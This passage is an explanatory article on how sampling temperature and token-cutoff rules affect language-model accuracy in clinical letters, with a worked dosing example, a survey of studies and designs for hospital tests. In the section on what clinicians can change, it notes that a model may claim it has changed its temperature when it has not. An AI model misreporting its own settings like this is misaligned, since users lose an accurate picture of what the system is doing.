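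If the correct dose is 10 mg, greedy decoding is wrong every time. Sampling gives the correct dose 20% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 30% at a temperature of 1, and at most about 34% at any temperature, so this model is usually wrong at every setting.

A hospital doesn't know in advance which case it faces, so it needs to combine them. Let $a$ be the share of such questions on which the 60% candidate is right, and suppose that the 30% candidate is right on all the others. Greedy decoding is then right with probability $a$, and sampling at a temperature of 1 with probability $0.6a + 0.3(1-a)$. Greedy decoding does better when

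$$a > 0.3 + 0.3a, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a > \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 43\% .$$

A calibrated model passes this test easily, because its 60% candidates are right 60% of the time. If its 30% and 10% candidates are also right 30% and 10% of the time, greedy decoding gets 60% of the answers right and sampling gets only 46% ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$). Sampling is more accurate only when the model is badly overconfident about its top candidate. Even then the gain is little use on a ward. When $a$ is right only 30% of the time, greedy decoding is right 30% of the time and sampling 39%, and both rates are too low to prescribe from.

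The temperature also affects whether the doctor can notice the model's uncertainty. With greedy decoding, five attempts should all give "5 mg", and the doctor would not see that the model put 40% of its probability on other doses. At a temperature of 1, the chance that all five attempts agree is only about 8%, so the doctor would probably see the disagreement. At 0.5, the chance is about 29%. A low temperature can therefore hide a gap in the model's knowledge that a higher one would expose, which is why consistency checks rely on sampling.

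Fastowski and colleagues use temperature to test how well a model knows a fact. They take a question that the model answers correctly at temperature zero, raise the temperature in steps of 0.2 and ask the question ten times at each step. The fact's "breaking temperature" is the temperature at which fewer than half the answers are right. If 5 mg is the correct dose in the example, its probability falls below one half at a temperature just under 1.7. A dose that the model knew better would have a higher breaking temperature.

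Changing the temperature can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If the correct dose is 2.5 mg and the model gives it almost no probability, every reasonable setting produces a wrong answer. For this reason, Freeman and colleagues at Trane Technologies, an air-conditioning manufacturer, do not treat temperature as a remedy for hallucination. They accept that a low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it can't correct associations that are missing, outdated or wrong in the model.

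### Small risks in a long answer

A discharge letter has hundreds of tokens, and the program draws each one at random. Suppose at a temperature of 1, every draw has a 99.9% chance of producing an acceptable token and a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful one. If the draws are independent, a 300-token letter has a 26% chance of containing at least one harmful token.

At a temperature of 1.5, the probability of the harmful token rises from 0.1% to about 1%, and the risk that the letter contains one rises to 95%. At 0.5, the token's probability is about one in a million, and the risk for the whole letter is 0.03%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 can therefore affect a long letter much more than the single dose, whose probability fell only from 60% to 52%.

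Real letters are less uniform than this. Many improbable tokens, such as an unusual synonym, are harmless, and the dangerous ones are concentrated in a few places, like doses and dates. Errors also cluster, since one mistake can lead to others.

Freeman and colleagues make a similar calculation for a list of ten items. If each item has a 90% chance of being right, the whole list is right only about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). They warn that this figure, too, assumes independent errors. Lowering the temperature would help only where the model already gave the right item the highest probability.

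### Cutting off improbable tokens

The example of the letter had only one harmful token at each step, but a real vocabulary has many thousands of unlikely tokens. If the 0.1% is divided equally among 1,000 of them, a temperature of 1.5 raises their combined probability to about 9%. Developers therefore often remove the least likely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest. There are three common rules:

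- Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, the $k$ most probable.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, starts with the most probable token and adds others in order until their probabilities sum to $p$. In Google's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-p of 0.5 excludes the least likely.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

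Here is what they do to the three doses at a temperature of 1.

| Rule | Doses that remain | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k with $k = 2$ | 5 mg and 10 mg | 67% and 33% |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 5 mg and 10 mg | 67% and 33% |
| Top-p of 0.5 | 5 mg | 100% |
| Min-p of 0.2 (a cut-off of 12%) | 5 mg and 10 mg | 67% and 33% |

The rules differ more when the probability is concentrated on one token or spread over many. If one token has a probability of 99%, top-k with $k = 40$ still keeps 39 unlikely tokens, whereas a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the most likely one. When the probability is spread over hundreds of tokens, a top-p of 0.95 keeps many weak candidates. Min-p sets its cut-off as a fraction of the most likely token's probability, so the cut-off is high when one token is much more likely than the rest and low when none is.

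The order of the operations also matters, so two products with the same settings can behave differently. In an older guide, Google described applying top-k, then top-p, then temperature, with defaults of 40 for top-k and 0.95 for top-p. With a top-p of 0.9, that order removes the 20 mg dose before the temperature can raise its probability. If a program applied a temperature of 1.5 first, the probabilities of 5 mg and 10 mg would add up to only 84%, so top-p would keep 20 mg.

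All these rules depend only on how probable each token is. If 20 mg were the correct dose, top-k with $k = 2$ would exclude it.

The idea that randomness harms accuracy has an influential early statement in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), by Nayeon Lee and colleagues. They objected that nucleus sampling allows the same randomness at every token. Near the start of a sentence many continuations are possible, but later words have to fit what is already there, so a random choice is more likely to make the sentence false. Their remedy, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers top-p as the sentence goes on:

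$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}) .$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $p$ is the starting value, $\lambda$ is a decay factor below 1 and $\omega$ is a floor. The value returns to $p$ at the start of each sentence.

With $p$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.9 and a floor of 0.3, top-p is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. If the dose is the fifth token of its sentence, the nucleus contains only 5 mg, because its 60% probability alone exceeds 0.59. Factual-nucleus sampling is then the same as greedy decoding at the token that matters most. It always chooses 5 mg, which prevents an unlucky draw if that dose is right but guarantees an error if the right dose is 10 mg.

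### Repeatability at temperature zero

Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but the makers don't promise this. Anthropic warned in older documentation that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0. A developer can also fix the seed, the number that starts the program's random draws, but Google describes this as a best effort that does not guarantee identical output.

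One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. A machine that keeps four significant digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A model's scores come from a huge number of such additions. Providers process many people's requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet hours.

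The difference in the computed probabilities is usually too small to matter. But if two doses are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit of their probabilities can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer will build on the new dose. The answer may also change because the maker updated the model or the product added something to the prompt, such as today's date.

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, show that a greedy answer can reveal little about the probabilities behind it. They imagine asking a model to choose between two brands of nappies before and after one brand, Pampers, cuts its price. If the cut raises the probability of Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, the greedy choice switches, although the model's preference has hardly changed. A much larger rise, from 0.01 to 0.49, leaves the greedy choice the same. On a ward, adding a patient's kidney function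 to the prompt could likewise raise the probability of the correct dose from 1% to 49% without changing the greedy answer.

Getting the same answer repeatedly at temperature zero is not evidence that the answer is true. A hundred replies of "5 mg" would show only that 5 mg is the model's most probable answer.

A repeatable system still makes errors easier to investigate. If a false dose reaches a patient's letter, the hospital will want to know which prompt and model version produced it. But no maker guarantees that the program will write the same letter again, so it's safer to store the prompt, the model version and the output when the letter is generated.

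### Which current models accept a temperature

Much advice about temperature predates the newest models, and users can no longer change the setting on many of them. The models without an adjustable temperature are mostly reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the model's "reasoning effort" to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so nobody can set a temperature for them. The restriction predates GPT-6. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer who tried a temperature of 0.2 with GPT-5 mini received an error message stating that the model supported only the default of 1. *Using GPT-6* also rules out requests for token probabilities while a model is reasoning,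 so a hospital cannot check those probabilities for signs of uncertainty in the model's answers.

Anthropic used to let users set the temperature from 0 to 1, with a default of 1. It suggested values near 0 for analytical or multiple-choice work and near 1 for creative writing, and some of the common advice probably comes from this. Since Claude Opus 4.7, its newer models have accepted only the default, and Anthropic now recommends guiding them by prompting. It says that even on the earlier models, a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs".

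The change has since reached Anthropic's smaller models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October, can reject a request that sets a temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts one, because a November note warns that the model's text may lack Anthropic's watermark if the request changes the temperature.

For Gemini 3, Google strongly recommends keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Looping is a common problem with greedy decoding. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model often becomes more likely to repeat it, and there is no random draw to break the cycle. A reasoning model may be especially prone to looping because it writes so much text before it answers.

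The temperature setting has no effect on some newer Gemini models. Requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can still include temperature, top-p or top-k, but none of them changes the output, according to a blog post by the developer Vincent Schmalbach that cites Google's migration guide.

| Maker | Models that accept a temperature | Models that reject or ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning effort at "none" | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the other three when they reason |
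| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3 (Google advises leaving it at 1.0) | Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |

For a hospital, a model that silently ignores the temperature setting is worse than one that rejects it, because an error message alerts the developer. Without one, a vendor can truthfully state that its software requests a temperature of 0 while every answer comes from ordinary sampling. The newer restrictions also prevent researchers from repeating Omar and colleagues' temperature-zero condition on a model like Claude Opus 5.

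Many settings menus now offer "reasoning effort" instead of temperature. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through before answering, whereas temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely token. A higher effort may help with faulty reasoning about an INR, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

### What a clinician can change

Most clinicians use a finished product, such as a chatbot or an AI scribe, which rarely has a temperature control. Typing "use a temperature of 0" into the chat doesn't change the setting, and can affect the answer only as any other words in the prompt would. The model may reply that it has changed the temperature, but it generates that reply at the temperature the product already uses.

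The user can still change the prompt and the documents supplied with it, and sometimes the model, the reasoning effort or whether the product searches the web. These changes can address causes of error that temperature doesn't affect. For example, pasting in the current drug monograph might raise the probability the model assigns to the correct dose from 30% to 95%, and greedy decoding and sampling would then both usually be right. The user can also ask the question again in a new conversation, though identical replies are much weaker evidence if the vendor has set the temperature close to zero.

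Anyone buying such a product should ask the vendor which model version it uses, what temperature the software sets and whether the model applies that setting. If the vendor can change any of these without notice, the hospital's error count may no longer apply to the product its staff are using.

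## Testing whether a higher temperature produces more false answers

In the example with three invented doses, a higher temperature caused more errors when the model's most probable answer was right and fewer when it was wrong. Only experiments can show how often each case occurs in real models. Several teams have run such experiments, and their results seem at first to disagree.

### A fall in accuracy on every set of questions

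Fastowski and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the common claim that a higher temperature produces more false answers. They tested GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and two Qwen models on general-knowledge questions from three public collections. The models had no documents to consult and could write at most five tokens per answer. For each model and collection, the team asked 1,000 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures up to 2.0, collecting 1.5 million answers in total.

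Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and every collection. The two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. GPT-4o mini and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. Size did not fully explain the differences, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model retained more of its accuracy on average than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

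However, the model had answered all the questions correctly at temperature zero, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. This selection suits the team's purpose of measuring how stable a model's correct answers are, but it overstates how much accuracy would fall on a mixed set of questions.

The dose example shows how much a test can exaggerate the loss of accuracy by keeping only the questions that greedy decoding gets right. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions and, on each one, assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to its three candidate answers. Greedy decoding gets 600 right. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gets 60% of those 600 right, so if we test only those, accuracy appears to fall from 100% to 60%. On the other 400 questions, accuracy rises from 0% to 25%. Across all 1,000, it falls from 60% to 46%, a loss of 14 points rather than 40.

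The better models also kept most of their facts even at a temperature of 2.0. Fastowski and colleagues combine two quantities for each fact: $t_b$, the breaking temperature, and $H$, the model's uncertainty at temperature zero on a scale from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, their score is

$$\frac{f+1}{f+2}, \quad\text{where}\quad f = (1-H)(t_b+1) - \frac{H}{t_b+1}.$$

A fact that breaks scores at most 0.8, which happens when it has no initial uncertainty and breaks only at 2.0, the highest temperature tested ($f = 3$). A fact that never breaks scores 1. The larger Qwen model averaged 0.935, so at least 67% of its facts never broke. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.923, so at least 61% of its facts never broke. For each fact that never broke, at least half of the ten answers were right at every temperature.

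Numerical answers tended to stay correct at higher temperatures than people's names did. The team suspects this is because a year or a count takes fewer tokens than a name, so there are fewer chances to sample a wrong one. A dose is also short, but this finding is reassuring only about doses that the model already gets right at low temperatures.

Fastowski and colleagues contrast their results with those of Renze and Guven (2024), who varied the temperature from 0 to 1.6 and found no significant effect on how accurately models solved problems.

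### Questions about supplied documents

Clinicians often want a model to answer from a document they provide, not from its memory. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) measured how often 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, hallucinate in this setting. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI and developed the test method. No other group has replicated the results with a different method. Generative AI drafted most of the paper and built its tables, which people then checked.

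The method starts with a database of invented facts. Software uses templates to turn the database into documents, so the right answer to every question is known in advance. Some questions ask about people or things that don't appear in the documents, so any specific answer is a fabrication. The clinical equivalent would be asking for the result of a scan the patient never had.

Roig gave all 35 models about 32,000 tokens of documents, and also tested 26 of them with 128,000 tokens and 11 with 200,000. Roig ran every model eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) and counted how often each temperature did best across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

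| Measure | Temperature 0 was best | One of the three higher settings was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding facts that are in the documents | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models. The table does not support so strong a claim, because temperature zero was compared with three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, each setting should have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23. Temperature zero had the lowest rate in 42, and the other three settings averaged 16 each. Someone who had to choose one setting without testing it would most often be right to choose zero. The same model appears at several lengths and on several machines, so the combinations are not independent and the margin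 is less certain than it looks.

Roig's evidence is stronger on the size of the effect. With 32,000 tokens of documents, a typical model's overall accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points between its best and worst temperatures, compared with more than 70 points between the best and worst models. Document length also mattered much more than temperature for some models. GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 7% of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens and to about 70% at 200,000, even at its best setting. By comparison, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 7.7% at a temperature of zero to 9.8% at 1.0.

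A low temperature also had a drawback. With long documents, some models repeated themselves endlessly, most often at temperature zero. The table shows the share of answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, for four of the worst-affected models.

| Model and document length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
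| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

An endless loop is not a hallucination, and a clinician would notice it at once. But a model that fails on one request in seven is not usable, and a hospital that puts years of records into a prompt could have this problem. At 32,000 tokens, most models almost never looped at any temperature.

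### Obscure facts and health questions

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about little-known details on which reputable sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model achieved complete recall if it gave both answers and no wrong one, and failed if it gave neither or asserted something false.

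They compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open-weight models and kept everything else the same.

| Model | Complete recall at 0 and at 1 | Failed recall at 0 and at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81%, 16.00% | 26.69%, 27.79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93%, 20.66% | 22.67%, 23.03% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49%, 22.67% | 23.03%, 24.41% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33%, 11.79% | 30.44%, 29.52% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a point for every model, and no change was statistically significant. Unlike Fastowski and colleagues, Pan and colleagues kept the questions the models got wrong, so gains on some questions could offset losses on others.

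Failed recall is closer to what a clinician worries about. It was slightly lower at temperature zero for three of the four models, by up to 1.4 points (15 questions), but Pan and colleagues report a significance test only for complete recall. Failed recall also includes replies of "I don't know", which the prompt encouraged. Even a real change would therefore not necessarily mean more false statements.

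The models' other settings may have reduced the effect of temperature. The recommended settings for the Qwen and Gemma models include a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. But GPT-OSS-120B had no such cut-off, and its complete recall barely changed either.

*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on health questions supplied with text that contained the answer. The questions came from two collections, MesaQA, which has consumers' questions, and PubMedQA, which draws on research articles. The models answered 400 questions from each collection at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The team converted every answer into a set of simple facts and scored its similarity to a reference answer from 0 to 1.

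| Model | MesaQA at 0 and at 1.0 | PubMedQA at 0 and at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.657, 0.641 | 0.522, 0.509 |
| Gemma | 0.689, 0.693 | 0.524, 0.520 |
| Mistral | 0.649, 0.644 | 0.514, 0.502 |
| Falcon | 0.604, 0.466 | 0.454, 0.385 |

Three models barely changed, while Falcon-7B lost almost a quarter of its score on the consumers' questions. Arumugam and colleagues call this drop the notable exception, but Falcon also declined on PubMedQA. It was the weakest model at every temperature. All four models scored highest at 0.3 on MesaQA and at zero on PubMedQA, so the best temperature depended on the questions.

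These scores measure how closely an answer resembles the reference, not how many errors it contains. An answer that gets only the dose wrong could still score high, so the scores could stay stable even if dangerous mistakes became slightly more common.

### Medical text and emergency diagnoses

In 2024, researchers varied the temperature in medical tasks whose answers are easy to check. One team had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini extract the number of participants from 996 reports of clinical trials. Another team gave three models the hospital records of 1,283 patients and asked them to predict deaths and lengths of stay and to assign medical codes. All these models are now old, and none of the tasks involved writing a letter or a note.

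*A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 ways of choosing tokens on tasks with longer output: translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue and medical image captioning. Five were deterministic, including greedy decoding and beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The other six drew tokens at random, for instance by temperature or top-k sampling.

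The deterministic methods scored higher by a statistically significant margin ($p = 0.0003$), but the median advantage was only 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model for summarization scored 0.2252 with greedy decoding and 0.2255 with temperature sampling. The gaps were wider in question answering, where beam search scored 0.420, greedy decoding 0.384, temperature sampling 0.362 and top-k sampling 0.314.

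These figures come from ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. "Increase the warfarin" and "reduce the warfarin" share two of their three words, although they are opposite instructions. Presacan and colleagues suggest that the choice of method could affect patient safety by leading to unsafe doses. This is plausible, but they did not count unsafe doses or any other false statements. They also tried several temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9 and reported the best result, which favors temperature sampling in the comparison. The study used only 100 items per task and models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it is a better guide to small models that a hospital runs itself than to large commercial ones.

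Specialised medical models were more sensitive to the method than general models, so settings that worked for a hospital's general model may not work for a medical model that replaces it.

The clearest clinical evidence for using a low temperature comes from a test of GPT-4o. *Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model* (2025) describes how the model was given four emergency cases: myxoedema coma (a severe thyroid crisis), ascending cholangitis (a bile duct infection), carbon monoxide poisoning and fungal meningitis. The researchers submitted each case 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1.0, both with and without physical examination findings. This produced 10,000 outputs, each with a leading diagnosis and two alternatives.

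With the examination findings, the leading diagnosis was right every time at temperature zero and 89.4% of the time at 1.0. In the published version, *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, the list of three diagnoses contained the right one in 92.6% of outputs at 1.0, so a doctor reading the whole list would not have found it there about 7% of the time. The scoring was reliable. A keyword search marked all the outputs, and two medical students who could not see its marks checked 1,000 of them. The students disagreed with each other on three, and an emergency physician agreed with the keyword search's mark each time.

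Most of the decline came from the one patient with cholangitis. Accuracy for that case fell to 70.4% at the highest temperature, producing 74 of the 106 wrong leading diagnoses. Accuracy for carbon monoxide poisoning stayed at 100% at every temperature. A different set of four cases could easily have produced a much larger or smaller fall.

The 250 repetitions measure the model's behaviour on these four cases very precisely, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform on other cases. At temperature zero the repeated answers were nearly the same, so the perfect score is effectively four correct diagnoses out of four. A model that diagnosed only 47% of such cases correctly would still have a 5% chance of getting all four right. The researchers also chose cases with unambiguous diagnoses. As in the work of Fastowski and colleagues, accuracy began at 100% and could not rise.

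Raising the temperature can improve accuracy when it starts low. In a test on radiology cases, GPT-4V diagnosed 41% correctly at a temperature of 0 and 49% at 1, and Gemini Pro Vision went from 29% to 39%. Both models are old, and even at 1 they misdiagnosed more than half of the cases.

### Variation and falsehood

*Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy by a Leading Language Model* also reports that the number of different diagnoses rose from 18 at temperature zero to 105 at 1.0. (The abstract calls this a 583% increase, but 105 is 483% more than 18.) The count covers every diagnosis that appeared at least once, including reasonable alternatives that a doctor would want to rule out, so the rise doesn't mean that the model hallucinated nearly six times as much. The leading diagnosis was wrong in about one output in ten.

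Variation is the extent to which repeated answers differ, and the error rate is the share that are wrong. A model can have a lot of one and little of the other. Imagine two settings and 100 questions about doses:

- At the low temperature, the model gives the right dose every time for 80 of the questions and the same wrong dose every time for the other 20.
- At the high temperature, it gives the right dose for each question 80% of the time.

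A clinician who asks one question once has a 20% chance of getting a wrong dose at either setting. Repeating the question helps only at the high temperature. If the clinician asks five times at that setting and the attempts are independent, there is about a 94% chance that at least three of the five replies will give the right dose.

Variation still matters in itself, because two patients with identical notes should not receive different advice by chance. Lowering the temperature is a reasonable way to reduce that unfairness.

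### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how accurate the models were at the start and how far the researchers raised the temperature.

| Experiment | Starting accuracy | Highest temperature | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastowski and colleagues | 100%, by selection | 2.0 | Accuracy fell for every model, by over 60% in the worst cases |
| *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* | 100%, on four cases | 1.0 | Accuracy fell by 10.6 points |
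| Roig | 25% to 97%, at each model's best setting | 1.0 | Typically about 2 points between best and worst settings |
| Pan and colleagues | 11% to 22% complete recall | 1.0 | Less than half a point |

The temperature range matters because improbable tokens, like the harmful ones in the long-letter example, become much more likely above a temperature of 1. Few clinical products would use a setting as high as 2.0, so the steepest part of the decline that Fastowski and colleagues measured is barely relevant to a hospital choosing between 0 and 1.

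Higher temperatures tend to affect weak models more. Falcon-7B and the small Llama models declined the most, probably because they spread probability more widely, which makes wrong tokens more likely to be chosen. However, size does not reliably predict the effect. The largest Llama model in Roig's tests, with 405 billion parameters, varied by almost 8 points between its best and worst temperatures.

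Temperature made little difference for most models when Roig and Arumugam and colleagues tested them with the answer in a supplied document. This may be because the document makes the right tokens much more probable, but Pan and colleagues found equally little change when models answered from memory. Supplied text can also contain errors, and temperature zero made no significant difference in the planted-detail test by Omar and colleagues, where the prompt itself contained the falsehood.

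Answer length is the largest gap in the evidence. Fastowski and colleagues limited answers to five tokens, far fewer than a discharge letter needs. The two studies with longer medical answers measured how similar those answers were to a reference text. None of these experiments counted the false statements in whole clinical letters at different temperatures, which is the number a hospital needs. None of them included the current flagship models either, many of which no longer let anyone change the temperature.

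Raising the temperature between 0 and 1 sometimes produces more errors, especially from weak models and on questions they would otherwise get right. The effect is often small, and a higher temperature can also reduce errors. The results are too inconsistent for a hospital to rely on a figure from any of these studies.

### A test a hospital can run

A hospital that can set its model's temperature can test whether a higher setting produces more false statements in its own letters. It should first check that the setting works, which it can do simply by asking the model to invent a patient's name 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the names are just as varied at 0, the setting is probably having no effect.

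The team then chooses one main comparison, for example a temperature of 0 against the vendor's default of 1. Trying four settings and reporting the best one risks the problem in Roig's count, where the best of three settings had an advantage over a single setting. If the team wants to explore more settings, it should confirm the apparent best one on new cases.

The cases should be a random sample of the records the model will handle, including difficult ones and those it gets wrong at temperature zero. The model version, prompt, documents and top-p must be the same at both temperatures. It's best to alternate between the two temperatures during the same hours, so that a vendor update can't affect only one of them.

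Clinicians mark the drafts without knowing which setting produced them. The main outcome could be whether a letter contains at least one false statement that might change treatment. They should record omissions, refusals and unfinished letters separately, because a setting that produces fewer false statements by leaving things out is not an improvement. Software can mark items like drug, dose and interval if the team checks a random sample by hand, as the researchers did in the emergency study.

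Since both settings write a letter for the same patient, the analysis should compare them patient by patient. Letters that are sound at both settings, or wrong at both, tell us nothing about which is better. Let $h$ be the share of patients whose letter is wrong only at the higher temperature and $l$ the share whose letter is wrong only at the lower one. The difference in error rates is $D = h - l$. For each patient the difference is 1, −1 or 0, and its variance is $h + l - D^2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients should be about

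$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(h + l - D^2)}{D^2}.$$

The 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$ before rounding, where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

| Wrong only at the higher temperature | Wrong only at the lower temperature | Difference | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | about 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | about 460 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | about 1,950 |

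A pilot with 50 patients can give rough estimates of $h$ and $l$. Most hospitals could not detect differences of about 2 points, like those Roig typically found, by having clinicians read letters.

Suppose the team tests 460 patients and finds 46 letters that are wrong only at the higher temperature and 23 that are wrong only at the lower one. McNemar's test, which Pan and colleagues also used in an exact form, divides the square of the difference by the sum:

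$$\frac{(46-23)^2}{46+23} \approx 7.7 .$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this is good evidence that the higher temperature causes more errors. If the split were 35 to 35, the test would show no difference, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3.6 to 3.6 points, so the hospital could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Repeated runs reduce the number of patients needed. Suppose temperature zero gives the wrong result for 10% of patients. At the higher temperature, the letters for those patients are wrong half the time, and the letters for everyone else are wrong one time in nine. This matches the middle row of the table, where the variance is 0.1475. About 0.114 of that comes from random sampling at the higher temperature, and the remaining 0.034 from real differences between patients. Averaging five letters per patient at the higher temperature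 divides the sampling part by five, which reduces the variance to about 0.056 and the number of patients needed to about 180.

The reading takes slightly longer, though. Marking six letters for each of 180 patients means 1,080 letters, compared with 920 for 460 patients with two letters each. At five minutes a letter, the team would need 90 hours to mark the 1,080. Repetition makes sense when suitable records are scarce, or when software can do most of the marking.

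If the team repeats the runs, it should calculate each patient's error rate at each setting and then compare the 180 pairs of rates, for instance with a paired t-test. Treating the 1,080 letters as separate observations would make the result look far more certain than it is. A few runs at temperature zero are also worth repeating, because identical prompts can still produce different letters at that setting.

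## Testing whether clinicians catch false output

Some drafts will contain false statements whatever temperature a hospital chooses, and the usual safeguard is the clinician who reads the draft before it goes out. AHRQ, the US government agency for health care quality research, notes that this safeguard depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

One reason clinicians miss false output is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. AHRQ distinguishes it from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially a very reliable one. Suppose a draft letter falsely states that clarithromycin does not affect warfarin. A doctor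 shows automation bias if she half remembers the interaction but trusts the letter over her own memory, and complacency if she only skims the letter after signing 200 sound ones.

### Noticing, accepting and acting

Failing to notice an error, accepting it and acting on it are separate events. If the family doctor of the woman with pneumonia received the letter, she would fail to notice the error if nothing about the sentence seemed odd to her. She would accept it if it became part of her own view of the patient, which can happen even when she has doubts. She would act on it if she therefore skipped the extra blood test that would have shown the INR rising. A pharmacist might still step in before any harm is done. A clinician can also act on a statement without accepting it, by signing a letter unread.

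*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. If both figures are shares of all the misread electrocardiograms, about two in five of the accepted errors led to treatment. Clinicians did not accept the other three-quarters of the wrong readings, which is evidence that review can work.

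Most experiments measure only whether clinicians accept false advice. They use vignettes, which are short written cases rather than real patients, and record the clinician's diagnosis after seeing the machine's advice. A wrong diagnosis doesn't show whether the clinician missed the error or noticed it and deferred to the machine.

### What a trial needs

To detect automation bias, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. They also need a comparison group that sees the same cases with sound advice, because some clinicians will misdiagnose a hard case whatever the advice. Markers should not know which group an answer came from, because deciding whether a written diagnosis is close enough to the correct one takes judgement.

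Ideally, a trial also includes a group that works without AI. Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with sound advice and 55% with flawed advice (the numbers are invented). A trial that compared only sound and flawed advice would find a gap of 30 points, but could not show that sound advice raised accuracy by 10 points and flawed advice lowered it by 20.

A hospital needs both parts to decide whether the tool is worth having. Let $g$ be the gain in accuracy from sound advice, $l$ the loss from flawed advice, and $e$ the share of cases in which the advice is flawed. The average effect of the tool is $(1-e)g - el$, which is positive when

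$$e < \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

If correct recommendations raise accuracy by 10 points and flawed ones lower it by 20, the tool raises average accuracy as long as fewer than a third of its recommendations are flawed. But every error counts equally in an average, and a hospital may refuse a tool that improves accuracy overall but causes a few disasters.

### A trial with physicians trained in AI

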